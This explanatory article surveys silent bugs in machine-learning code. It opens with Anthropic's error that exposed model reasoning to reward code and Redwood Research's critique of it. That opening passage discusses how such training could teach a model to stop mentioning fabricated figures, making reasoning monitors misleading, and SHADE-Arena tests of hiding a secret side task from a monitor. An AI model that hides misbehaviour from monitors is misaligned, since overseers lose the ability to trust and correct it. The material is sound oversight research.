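The error affected training on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, on office work, and on a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which play the same role as the reward model in OpenAI's 2019 experiment.

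How much harm this did depends on how the reward code used the text. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right number would give the same reward regardless of the reasoning, but a preference model might not. Suppose the model being trained writes in its reasoning that a file is missing and that it will invent the figures, and a preference model gives such episodes a low score. Training can then raise the reward either by making the model invent figures less often or by making it stop mentioning that it does.

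Task scores could not show this defect because they depend only on the result, and both kinds of model may produce equally good results. Average reward would rise during training in either case. A monitor that reads the reasoning would be misleading, because it would find fewer incriminating passages and make the model look better behaved.

Anthropic checked its training tasks, but for other problems. Before training, it looked for instructions that didn't match the reward and for tasks that allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the work. During training, a monitor searched the episodes for bad behavior. In a test on realistic reward hacks, a key part of this monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. These checks examined the tasks and the model's behavior, but this defect was in the list of inputs that the reward code received.

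Two of Anthropic's measurements bear on whether the error changed the model:

- Researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. It was therefore not hiding useful information in the exact wording, at least in mathematics.
- In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8%. Anthropic called this a "modest but notable change" in the ability to control what the reasoning contains.

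Neither result isolates the effect of the error. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, which could by itself explain the higher success rate. The same error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Opus 4.6 is not an error-free baseline. Measuring the error's effect would require training the model again without it. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the error had affected the model's reasoning and that some effect on its ability to keep secrets was plausible.

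Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) describes two earlier incidents of this kind. A separate technical error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, had also been exposed, but apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this, so the incident is a doubtful example of a silent bug.

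Redwood, an AI safety research organization, argued that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning text, the chance that 100 random inputs all lack it is about 0.02% (0.92^100). The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, and a 95% chance would have required about 30,000 samples. Redwood suggested checking the end of training more closely, since a few samples may have more influence there, and changing the reasoning text in some episodes to see whether the reward changes.

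The audit also works only if the person reading the samples knows that reasoning text doesn't belong there. Redwood guessed that many groups had built training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking for this error across all of them, though it called its account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation. It estimated that someone could have noticed the error in a few hours during the training of the earlier models, and that a process to catch faulty tasks beforehand would have taken one person about two weeks.

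The main harm was lost confidence. Redwood wrote that the error makes it harder to know whether a model's reasoning reflects an intention to misbehave, and warned that later models could inherit the problem. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, so reasoning habits can pass between models without any further error.

Redwood acknowledged limits to its criticism. One of its researchers guessed that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these accidents aren't the main cause. The researcher thought it more likely that the models don't separate reasoning from answers very strictly and sometimes think in the answer, which is graded during training. Redwood also noted that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on the chain of thought, and that the company probably took more care with the parts it did rely on. Anthropic judged that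 its errors posed no significant safety risk in a model of this capability, but that the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

### Faults in serving code

Bugs can be masked in similar ways after training. In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults in its serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. The faults did not damage the models' weights. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third could make the software miss the most probable next token.

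Users complained about worse answers, but Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline. The company said this was partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model can correct a wrong token later in the same solution, and a benchmark that marks only the final answer then counts the solution as correct. If a fault affected 1 reply in 100 and the model recovered in nine cases out of ten, the score would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which is easily lost in the normal variation between runs. A user who got one of the bad replies would see the fault directly.

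Developers can check for a serving bug by running the same weights on correct software and comparing the outputs. To make the equivalent comparison for a training bug, they would need a second training run.

### What the public record leaves out

These are the cases that developers found and chose to publish. If BLOOM's developers had not had a second error to investigate, they might not have noticed the drift until they merged the finished model. They might never have noticed a bug that affected all copies equally.

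Whether defects in a training run become public depends on who trained the model. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists six public training logs from 2021 to 2023, from BigScience, Meta, the Chinese research group THUDM, Hugging Face and Bloomberg. It lists none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which trained many of the strongest models of those years. Of the 88 silent errors that Jiang and colleagues collected, 70 came from GitHub, 16 from discussion forums and only two from industrial reports. BigScience is prominent here more because it ran its project in public than because of the quality of its code.

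Anthropic's disclosures are unusual for a leading company, but they are still incomplete. Anthropic withheld some content from the passage on the reward code in the public version of its report, citing intellectual property. The 8% figure is the company's own count, which outsiders can't check.

Some other cases circulate only as rumors. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, a blog post on how companies train large models, relays an unnamed person's account of a bug in OpenAI's original GPT-4 run. The software supposedly used fp16 to add up numbers from many GPUs. This format can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but the next one it can represent is 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048 again, and a program that adds 1 ten thousand times ends up with about a fifth of the correct total. The post incorrectly says that the total gets stuck at 1,024 and is off by a factor of ten,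 but the mechanism is real. Small gradients added to a large running total would disappear in the same way, without an error message.

The post also repeats a rumor about Meta's Llama 4, a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If each expert selects its tokens from the whole text, its selection of an early token can depend on later tokens. The model then trains with information that it won't have when it generates text one token at a time. According to the rumor, this explains the model's disappointing results. The post's only evidence for either story is conversations.

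## How common are silent bugs?

Nobody can count unnoticed bugs, so every published figure for silent bugs covers only those that someone found. Researchers have collected silent bugs from bug reports, help forums, automated tests of libraries and second implementations of published methods. Each source reveals only some kinds of bug.

### Bug reports on TensorFlow

Tambon and colleagues collected 1,168 closed GitHub reports labeled "bug" that concerned Keras, the part of TensorFlow that people use to build and train networks. Three of the researchers independently read every report and voted on whether it described a real, reproducible bug that didn't stop the program and had since been fixed. They unanimously accepted 57 reports and rejected 1,032. After discussing the split votes and removing duplicates, user mistakes and an unresolved case, they had 77 silent bugs.

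That is 6.6% of the reports, but the figure depends heavily on what researchers count. Tambon and colleagues cite a broader study of 250 TensorFlow bugs, of which up to 47 (19%) fell into categories that could be silent.

They sorted the 77 into seven types. They also surveyed 103 developers, mostly with one to five years of TensorFlow experience, and asked whether they had ever met each type:

| Type of bug | Number | Share of the 77 | Developers who had met it |
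|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 29.9% | 45% |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | 20.8% | 48% |
| Wrong displayed message | 15 | 19.5% | 34% |
| Wrong save or reload | 10 | 13.0% | 47% |
| Wrong output shape | 6 | 7.8% | 51% |
| Slow running or excess memory | 4 | 5.2% | 55% |
| Wrong network structure | 3 | 3.9% | 28% |

One of the wrong calculations is the same average of averages that affected gradient accumulation. Keras averaged the mean losses of a batch of two examples (10) and a batch of one (9) and reported 9.5 instead of 9.67, though the gradients were correct. In one case of a wrong parameter setting, a user stored the learning rate in a variable and later set it to zero, but Adam kept changing the weights.

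The researchers also rated each bug's impact on a four-level scale. Level 1 bugs affect only the display, level 2 bugs give the user wrong information about the model, level 3 bugs change how the model runs with little effect on its output, and level 4 bugs change its results. Thirteen of the 23 wrong calculations were level 4. One level 1 bug made a progress bar print hundreds of thousands of equals signs. The 77 bugs therefore include both harmless display errors and the bug that cut a reloaded model's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

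The types that more developers had met tended to be slightly rarer among the 77 bugs (rank correlation −0.24). With only seven types, that is weak evidence, but the most commonly met type, slow running or excess memory use, accounted for just four of the bugs. Tambon and colleagues suggest that TensorFlow's developers fixed serious bugs faster. If so, reports of minor bugs would stay open longer, and a sample of closed reports would miss them.

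The researchers recruited for the survey by emailing 4,187 people and posting on Reddit, so those who answered were probably unusually interested in the subject. Respondents also couldn't report bugs they had never recognized. One wrote of a wrong parameter setting, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

### Questions on PyTorch's forum

Hong, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs*, studied bugs in programs that use PyTorch. They collected 13,241 of the most viewed questions with an accepted solution from PyTorch's official forum. A search for "silent bugs" found only one post, so they searched for "performance", "accuracy", "learning rate", "loss" and "slower" instead, which brought the collection to 14,523.

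Hong and colleagues ran every post through the chatbot BingChat twice and kept those it classified both times as describing a clear problem without an error message. Two of the researchers read the remaining 14%, about 2,000 posts, and kept 365. In a trial on 200 posts, BingChat had classified only 74.4% correctly, so it probably discarded some silent bugs. The researchers describe no check of the rejected posts.

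Mistakes in training and running the network caused 196 of the 365 bugs, or 54%. In 62 of these, the programmer used the wrong loss or activation function or combined them wrongly. A typical mistake is applying softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, at the end of a network trained with PyTorch's cross-entropy function, which already applies it. The second softmax receives numbers between 0 and 1, which are too close together for it to give any category a probability near 1. With ten categories, the highest probability it can produce is *e*/(*e* + 9), or about 0.23, so the loss can never fall below 1.46. The most probable category stays the same, so accuracy can still look good.

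Another 56 programs left out or misplaced a step such as clearing the gradients. In 47 more, the programmer broke the chain of recorded operations that PyTorch follows back from the loss to compute gradients. Errors in handling data caused 59 bugs, and errors in using GPUs caused 20.

The other 90 concerned the model itself, and 40 of those were poor hyperparameters, which are design mistakes and not silent bugs in the strict sense. Without those 40, the total would be 325.

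About 81% of the 365 bugs produced visibly abnormal output, such as a loss that didn't fall or an accuracy stuck at zero. The sample probably overrepresents such bugs, because people ask for help when something looks wrong, and Hong and colleagues searched for words such as "loss" and "accuracy". A defect like the drifting copies in BLOOM, which left loss and accuracy looking normal, would be unlikely to appear in the sample.

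Half of the posts, 181, matched one of 14 recurring patterns. Hong and colleagues report that missing operations are the most common kind, at 42.9%, and conclude that redundant operations, at 7.1%, are unlikely to cause silent bugs. But these percentages match 6 and 1 out of 14, so they seem to measure how many patterns are of each kind rather than how many people made the mistake. One redundant operation, applying softmax twice, belongs to the largest single group of causes.

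### Bugs that no user had reported

Zhang and colleagues looked for silent bugs in libraries by fuzzing, or running software on large numbers of generated test cases to find failures. Their tool, TransFuzz, starts from 7,466 old PyTorch bug reports. For each report, a language model identifies the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and a way to detect it. TransFuzz then looks for functions that do similar work, and a language model writes code to test them for the same fault. For example, one report was about a function that checks whether a GPU supports the bf16 number format. TransFuzz tested the equivalent function for another type of processor and found that it gave the wrong answer.

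The tool generated 35,909 test programs, and the language models it used cost $89 in total. It found 31 previously unreported silent bugs in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7. In 14 cases a function didn't work as expected, seven bugs were misleading messages and four were wrong outputs. The other six were each of a different type, including a wrong gradient. Twenty-three of the bugs had been in PyTorch for more than three years. The researchers also tested TensorFlow and MindSpore, another library for neural networks, but only for crashes, because a test for silent errors doesn't transfer reliably from one library to another.

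Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 31 bugs PyTorch's developers have confirmed or fixed. Twelve of their findings across the three libraries received entries in the public register of security vulnerabilities, but 11 of those were crashes and only one was a silent bug, a fault in saving and reloading.

About 29% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz reported were false alarms. In one case, the gradients of an attention function, a component of language models, differed between ordinary and compiled execution. PyTorch's developers initially marked the report as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they decided that the difference was an acceptable result of the compiler's optimizations. Whether this was a bug depended on how much numerical error they were willing to accept.

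### Language models as auditors

TransFuzz uses several rounds of checking because a language model classifies these cases poorly on its own. Zhang and colleagues collected 78 difficult alarms, of which 22 were real bugs. When a model was given only the test program and its output, 30.8% of the alarms it accepted were real, compared with 28.2% if it had accepted every alarm. With the full procedure, which compares each alarm with the original bug report, 65.5% of the accepted alarms were real, and the model identified about 90% of the real bugs.

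Hong and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a comparison for their own detection tool. They gave it 192 pieces of users' code from the forum, 129 with a silent bug and 63 without, and asked it to list potential issues. It found 51.9% of the bugs, and 76.1% of its alarms were correct. That works out to 67 bugs found and 21 false alarms, so it flagged a third of the correct code. Amazon's code checker, CodeGuru, raised no false alarms but found only two bugs.

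Both tests used models well behind those of 2026, so the rates don't indicate what a current model would find. The forum test was also easier in one respect than auditing a real project, because it used short code excerpts that someone had already chosen as relevant to a problem.

### Checks of published methods

OpenAI (2017) reported in *OpenAI Baselines: DQN* that six of ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms had subtle bugs, which a community member had found and the code's author had confirmed. The mild bugs included ignoring the gradients of some examples, and a serious one made the code report scores higher than the true result.

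OpenAI didn't say how it chose the ten. Even if they were a random sample, six out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 26% to 88%. The other four may have had bugs that nobody had found, so six is a minimum for this group.

OpenAI's own code had a similar problem. Its program for learning video games converted the screen to gray, and a wrong setting for green made the fish in the game Seaquest disappear from the converted images. The program played badly until the researchers looked at those images.

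A silent bug can also support a false belief about which method is better. Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. It offers two training methods. Skip-gram uses a word to predict its neighbors, while continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) uses the average of the neighbors' vectors to predict the word in the middle. CBOW is much faster, but several groups, including word2vec's inventors, found that its vectors were worse.

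İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020), in *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, traced this difference to a missing factor. Stratos had himself reported the difference in a 2015 paper. CBOW averages the vectors of *C* neighboring words:

*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*_C)/*C*

If the gradient of the loss with respect to this average is *g*, then by the chain rule the gradient for each of the *C* neighbors' vectors is *g*/*C*. The original word2vec program and Gensim, a popular library, used *g* instead, so with five neighbors each update was five times too large.

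Lowering the learning rate can't fully correct this. Word2vec and Gensim choose the number of neighbors at random for each word, so the size of the error keeps changing. CBOW also learns a second set of vectors for the words it predicts, and their gradients were correct, so the overall update pointed in the wrong direction. Suppose that each vector's correct gradient has the same length and that CBOW also compares the middle word with *k* random wrong words. The cosine of the angle between the faulty and the correct update is then

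(*C*² + *k* + 1) / √((*C*³ + *k* + 1)(*C* + *k* + 1))

For *C* = 5 and *k* = 5 this is 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees. A small enough step in the faulty direction still lowers the loss, so the vectors improved with training.

İrsoy and colleagues wrote their own implementation and trained vectors on Wikipedia with and without the missing factor. Across five tests of word similarity and analogy, the average score was 64.7 for faulty CBOW, 66.0 for skip-gram and 68.9 for corrected CBOW. When they used the vectors to find names in text, Gensim's CBOW scored 84.4, Gensim's skip-gram 88.4 and corrected CBOW 87.8. Gensim's faulty CBOW vectors, however, did better than the corrected ones at classifying the sentiment of sentences (86.7% against 85.3%) and at judging whether a sentence answers a question (70.7% against 68.6%).

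The comparison may also have favored the corrected version. The researchers tried four learning rates, and Gensim's CBOW did best at the lowest, 0.025, so an even lower rate might have helped it. On a larger collection of web text, the gap between their faulty and corrected CBOW shrank from 4.2 points to 1.5. They also note that fastText, another library with the same error by default, had already produced CBOW vectors that beat skip-gram with more tuning and much more data. The missing factor put CBOW at a disadvantage under common settings, but developers could partly make up for it with tuning and data.

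Users had pointed out the error in public reports to both Gensim and fastText before the paper appeared.

### How each method distorts the count

A bug entered the TensorFlow sample only if a user noticed it, suspected the library and reported it, and the developers then reproduced and fixed it. Bugs with large, repeatable effects in short programs are the most likely to meet these conditions. A bug that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point in a long training run would usually go unnoticed.

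A reimplementation can expose smaller errors, but only if it doesn't contain the same ones. Checking Gensim's CBOW against the original word2vec program would not have revealed the missing factor, because both lacked it. People also tend to reimplement popular methods, and they probably look harder for a bug when the results are disappointing than when they are surprisingly good.

Fuzzing finds bugs whether or not they have ever caused anyone a problem. More than half of the 31 PyTorch bugs appear only when a program combines certain functions, and some may never have affected a training run. TransFuzz looks for variations on known bugs, so it is likely to miss errors unlike any in the old reports. It also tests only libraries, whereas Hong and colleagues found their bugs in the scripts that use them.

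Scanning many projects for one known mistake, as Pärnamaa did for repeated NumPy random numbers, gives a clearer rate, but only for that mistake. Someone also has to discover the mistake before anyone can scan for it.

In principle, researchers could estimate how many bugs remain in a piece of code by having two people review it independently. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's bugs. If that reviewer also found half of all the bugs, there are 30 in total, and five remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. With silent bugs, both reviewers are likely to find the obvious ones and miss the hard ones, so the estimate would be too low. Researchers can also insert known bugs and measure how many a check catches, but the result may not apply to bugs that nobody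 thought to insert.

The percentages for each type of bug are therefore unreliable. Performance problems account for 5% of the TensorFlow bugs, although 55% of the surveyed developers had encountered one. Wrong calculations account for 30% of the TensorFlow bugs, while wrong outputs, the closest type in Zhang and colleagues' list, account for 13% of the PyTorch bugs.

The evidence that silent bugs persist despite heavy use is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on a representative sample. The CBOW error remained in widely used software for seven years, and most of the bugs that TransFuzz found had been in PyTorch for more than three. There is also good evidence that certain mistakes recur, since forum users kept forgetting the same steps and the same averaging error appeared in both Keras and Transformers.

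## Why does a network still learn when the code is wrong?

The CBOW error lasted seven years partly because the faulty updates still lowered the loss, even though they pointed in the wrong direction. Training can work despite many errors like this one because an update only has to point roughly downhill, optimizers such as Adam cancel some errors almost exactly, and a network's weights can sometimes adapt to a mistake in the code.

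### Which wrong updates still lower the loss

Suppose that correct code would subtract *ηg* from the weights, where *g* is the gradient and *η* the learning rate, but faulty code subtracts *ηu* instead. If *η* is small, the loss changes by about

−*η*(*g* · *u*)

The inner product *g* · *u* multiplies *g* and *u* entry by entry and adds up the results. When the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, this sum is positive and the loss falls. Many entries of *u* can be wrong, some even in sign, as long as the sum stays positive.

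Whether a larger step lowers the loss also depends on the curvature of the loss. Suppose each step subtracts *ηu* from the weights, where *η* is the learning rate, and the correct gradient *g* has a positive dot product with *u*. If the gradient changes by at most *K* per unit of distance, the loss is certain to fall when *η* is less than 2(*g* · *u*)/(*K*|*u*|²), where |*u*| is the length of *u*. For a given length of *u*, this limit falls as the angle between *u* and *g* grows, so a program with a bug may need a lower learning rate than a correct one. A developer who tunes the learning rate may therefore settle on a lower value without discovering the bug.

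A network with two weights shows what can happen next. Its loss is (*w*₁² + *w*₂²)/2, so the correct gradient is simply (*w*₁, *w*₂) and the lowest loss is 0. Training starts at (3, 1), where the loss is 5, with a learning rate of 0.01. The first component of the gradient is always right, and the table shows the effect of different bugs in the second:

| Second component | Angle to the correct gradient at the start | Loss after 55 steps | Eventual loss |
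|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0° | 1.66 | 0 |
| Twice too large | 15° | 1.54 | 0 |
| Too large by 0.2 | 3° | 1.61 | 0.02 |
| Always zero | 18° | 1.99 | 0.5 |
| Wrong sign | 37° | 2.98 | Grows without limit |

The loss falls at each of the first 55 steps in all five runs, and two of the buggy runs have a lower loss than the correct one at step 55. The starting angle does not reliably predict the damage, since doubling the second component gives a larger angle than adding 0.2 to it but leaves no lasting error. With the wrong sign, the second weight grows while the first shrinks. After 55 steps they are about equal, the angle reaches 90 degrees, and the loss starts to rise.

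### How large an error can be

An error that is shorter than the gradient cannot turn it by 90 degrees. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, turned this observation into a bound for SGD. They split the error into a part that shrinks with the gradient and a part that doesn't, and assume that its squared length is at most

*m*|*g*|² + *ζ*²

where *m* is below 1. Ignoring the randomness of the batches, the average squared length of the gradient over *T* steps is then at most

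2*F*/(*Tη*(1 − *m*)) + *ζ*²/(1 − *m*)

Here *F* is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. The first term shrinks as training continues, while the second stays constant. An error half as long as the gradient has *m* = 0.25 and *ζ* = 0, so the second term is zero and the run needs at most about a third more steps. If batch noise dominates, the increase is about 78%.

The bug that adds 0.2 has *m* = 0 and *ζ*² = 0.04. Training settles at *w*₂ = −0.2, where the squared gradient is exactly 0.04, so this example reaches the floor.

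A program can even discard most of the gradient and still reach the minimum. To save communication between processors, some training code sends only the largest components of the gradient. If it keeps 10 of every 100, *m* is at most 0.9 and the run may need up to ten times as many steps, but the floor is zero. This works because a skipped weight keeps its gradient. Once the other weights have improved, its component is among the largest, so the program then sends it. A bug that always drops the same component, as in the fourth row of the table, leaves that weight without any updates.

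The bound limits the size of the gradient, but not always the loss. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example with one weight, *x*, whose loss rises with a slope of 1 wherever *x* is above 1. If a bug subtracts 2 from the gradient, making it −1, a weight that starts above 1 moves away from the minimum forever at any learning rate. The true gradient stays within its bound, but the loss grows without limit. To bound the loss as well, they have to assume that a small gradient means the loss is close to its minimum, which may not be true of a neural network.

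They also assume a constant learning rate. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) extends such results to optimizers that adapt their step sizes, including RMSProp, a relative of Adam. In its experiments on a convex problem, the effect of a constant gradient error never disappeared. An error that shrank in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of steps did not change the rate of convergence.

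### Why Adam cancels a wrong scale

If a bug multiplies the loss by 4, SGD takes steps four times as large, but Adam's steps hardly change, because the factor cancels when Adam divides the gradient by its typical size. For a steady gradient of 0.01, the step changes by less than one part in a million.

Adam does this separately for each weight, so it also cancels a constant factor that affects only some weights. The eightfold gradients in DeepSeek-V4-Flash were an error of this kind.

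The cancellation fails, for example, when gradients are so small that the constant *ε* in Adam's denominator is no longer negligible. With *ε* at its usual value of 0.00000001, a steady gradient of the same size gives a step of half the learning rate. Multiplying the loss by 4 raises the step to 0.8 of the learning rate, a 60% increase.

Gradient clipping can also prevent any single scaling factor from undoing the bug. Suppose the limit is 1 and two successive gradients have lengths 0.1 and 2. Correct code leaves the first alone and shortens the second to 1. With the bug, the lengths are 0.4 and 8 before clipping and 0.4 and 1 after it, so the first gradient counts four times as much relative to the second as it should.

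If the code adds a penalty to the gradient without the factor of 4, the penalty becomes a quarter as strong relative to the rest of the gradient. AdamW's weight decay isn't part of the gradient, so it is unaffected.

Adam cancels out a wrong scale factor in the loss only if the factor stays constant. If the loss becomes four times as large during a run, Adam's average of the gradient adjusts within a few dozen steps, but its average of the squared gradient takes thousands. With steady gradients and the default settings, Adam's updates grow to about 3.2 times their proper size after roughly 25 steps, then slowly return to normal.

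### Random weights in the backward pass

A network can also learn despite a much larger mistake than a wrong scale. To find the gradient, training code uses backpropagation, which measures the error at the output and passes it backward through the layers, multiplying it by each layer's own weights. Using different weights in the backward pass would normally be a serious bug.

In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues deliberately replaced the weights that carry errors backward through the network with random numbers that never changed. They tried this method, which they called feedback alignment, because the brain is unlikely to keep an exact copy of its forward connections for sending errors back. On a test of recognizing handwritten digits, the average error over 20 runs was 2.1% with feedback alignment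 and 2.4% with backpropagation.

Feedback alignment works because the forward weights adapt to the random feedback weights. In a simple network, weights *W*₀ connect the input *x* to a hidden layer, and weights *W* connect that layer to the output. Backpropagation sends the output error *e* to the hidden layer as *W*ᵀ*e* (ᵀ swaps rows and columns), while feedback alignment sends *Be*, where *B* is random. At first the two signals are about 90 degrees apart, so *Be* is almost useless. But each update to *W*₀ depends on *B*, so *B* affects the activity of the hidden layer. The updates to *W* depend on that activity, so *W* gradually comes to resemble *B*ᵀ. The angle then shrinks, although it never reaches zero.

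Keeping some information about the true weights helps. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), a variant that keeps only the signs of the forward weights has approached backpropagation's performance on ImageNet.

Feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through purely random weights, fails in deeper networks. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Backpropagation reached 71.9% accuracy and feedback alignment 1.4%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. They traced the failure partly to updates that kept moving the weights in the same few directions, which gave the forward weights little chance to align with the random ones.

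Adding two common components, the Muon optimizer and a type of normalization layer, recovered much of the lost performance. With both, feedback alignment reached 46.1% and backpropagation reached 75.2%. How well a network tolerates an error therefore depends on the rest of the training setup as well as on the error. In a modern setup, the same wrong backward pass could make the model look weak instead of broken.

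### Random and systematic label errors

Networks can also learn from data in which many labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. Suppose a bug in the data loader replaces half of the labels with labels chosen at random from ten categories. A picture of a cat then has the label "cat" 55% of the time and each other label 5% of the time. The average cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts exactly these probabilities, so "cat" still gets the highest probability. If the network doesn't memorize the wrong labels, its training loss can't fall below about 1.68, but it could still classify pictures correctly.

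A network can still learn the right classes from partly wrong labels if the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of input. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if a bug labels 60% of cats as dogs, the network gets the lowest loss by classifying cats as dogs, and more data won't help. Even when the correct label is the most common, random labels add noise to every gradient, so the network needs more examples to learn the same thing.

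### What happens to bugs that researchers insert

In fault injection, researchers put known bugs into a program and record what happens. Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, used an automatic tool to change one line at a time in two programs from scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library. A change might replace a plus with a minus or reverse a condition. The tool made 576 versions of a small neural network and 732 of logistic regression, a simpler classifier. The researchers ran each version on nine small datasets:

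| Result | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The altered line never ran | 39% | 51% |
| Same accuracy as the original | 25% | 25% |
| Crash or a run that didn't end | 27% | 18% |
| Different accuracy | 9% | 5% |

Leotta and colleagues concluded that about two thirds of the bugs were silent, but most of those were in code that the experiment never used, so they don't show that learning tolerates errors. Among the runs that used the buggy code and didn't crash, 74% for the neural network and 83% for logistic regression had exactly the same accuracy as the original. Even these figures may overstate the tolerance, because accuracy on a small test set is a coarse measure. One dataset had only 75 test examples, so its accuracy could change only in steps of 1.3 percentage points.

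When the accuracy changed, it sometimes improved. This happened in 64 of 464 neural network runs and 48 of 335 logistic regression runs.

Thirteen of the 1,308 bugs lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on one dataset and by at most 5 on each of the others. In one, the tool changed a subtraction to an addition in the code for logistic regression. Accuracy fell by 38 points on a dataset of people grouped by body mass index, but by no more than 1.3 points on each of the other eight. scikit-learn's tests missed two of the thirteen bugs, including this one.

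A larger experiment, reported by Jia, Zhong and colleagues in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, avoided the problem of unused code by altering only lines that ran during training. They inserted bugs into three implementations of a neural network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and into the different library each was built on. Of the 1,832 buggy versions, 1,101 (60%) finished without an error message, 727 crashed and four never ended.

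When the tool added 1 to a number in the code, 80% of the versions finished normally, but only 26% did when it reversed a test of whether an item was in a list. A program can usually still run with a wrong number, but a reversed condition often makes it run code meant for another situation or triggers an error check.

The buggy versions that finished had a median accuracy close to that of the correct programs. After removing five versions with impossible accuracies (one was 884,543), Jia and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in any of the three implementations. But comparing the groups can't show that each bug was harmless. Fifty versions had unusually low accuracy, including one in which a reversed condition switched off a layer's activation function. The researchers also ran each buggy version only once, so random variation between runs could have hidden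 a small loss of accuracy.

Some of the inserted bugs did not change what the program computed. In one case, the program took the wrong branch of a condition, but both branches did the same calculation under the settings in use. The 60% therefore combines bugs that made no difference, bugs that training compensated for and bugs that did some harm. Both experiments used small classifiers, so their percentages may not apply to large language models.

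### A model that trained only half its weights

In *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch* (2025), Elana Simon describes a small network, trained on a MacBook, that learned for a while despite a bug. It had an encoder layer that turned the input into a larger set of mostly zero values and a decoder layer that reconstructed the input from them. The loss stopped falling much too early. Simon tried other learning rates, schedules and layer sizes, and spent days assuming the mistake was in her own code.

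She then looked at the weights. The decoder's were changing, but the encoder's were identical to their initial values.

The fault was in PyTorch's code for Apple's GPUs, in versions before 2.4. Simon's program initialized the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, which gave its weights an unusual layout in memory. Adam's running averages inherited this layout. Two of Adam's operations computed the right results for data in this layout, but wrote them to a temporary location and never copied them back. The gradients were correct and no error appeared.

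The loss still fell because the inner product was positive. The encoder's part of the update was zero, but the decoder's part pointed downhill. The decoder learned to reconstruct the input as well as it could from an encoder that never improved. The fourth row of the table shows the same effect on a smaller scale, with one weight reaching its best value while the other never moves.

Upgrading PyTorch fixed the operations that had frozen the encoder. As of October 2025, some random-number functions still had the same bug on macOS versions before 15, and Simon had submitted a fix.

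### Where tolerance ends

The 90-degree condition only protects training if *g* is the gradient of the loss the developer intended. When the bug is in the loss itself, the optimizer can minimize the wrong loss perfectly. Whether the network still learns the intended task then depends on whether the gradients of the two losses point in roughly the same direction. They usually would with the faulty gradient accumulation, because it gave tokens the wrong weights but never negative ones. The gradient of OpenAI's reversed reward pointed the opposite way on sentiment, so the model learned the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

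Even when the loss is right, calling a network "robust" to a bug means only that it still learns. The useful comparison is with a network in which the affected part is not trained. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026) made this comparison for feedback alignment in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with three seeds, along with a version in which the middle layers kept their random initial weights while the first and last layers and the normalization learned.

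Backpropagation reached 60.7% accuracy, and feedback alignment, whose backward pass is wrong, reached 34.5%. Guessing would give 10%. The version with frozen middle layers reached 34.9%, so the changes feedback alignment made to those layers throughout training made the network no more accurate than if they had stayed random.

The learning signal also pointed partly in the right direction. The cosine of the angle between it and the correct gradient averaged 0.48, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a similar network with four middle blocks, the average was 0.23, but the cosine was 0.95 for the last block and 0.01 for the first. The average over layers can therefore be positive even when some layers receive almost no useful signal.

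A variant that sends the output error directly to every layer did even worse. Its average cosine was also positive, at 0.19, but its accuracy was 29.7%, so training the middle layers this way was worse than not training them.

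## Why do loss curves and benchmark scores miss the defect?

The comparison with a frozen network showed how little feedback alignment had taught the middle layers, but developers rarely run such a comparison. They usually watch the loss curve during training and check a few benchmark scores at the end, and both can look normal even when the code has a silent bug.

### The faulty code also calculates the loss

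When the bug is in the loss itself, the curve can fall as smoothly as in a correct run, because it plots whatever number the code calculates.

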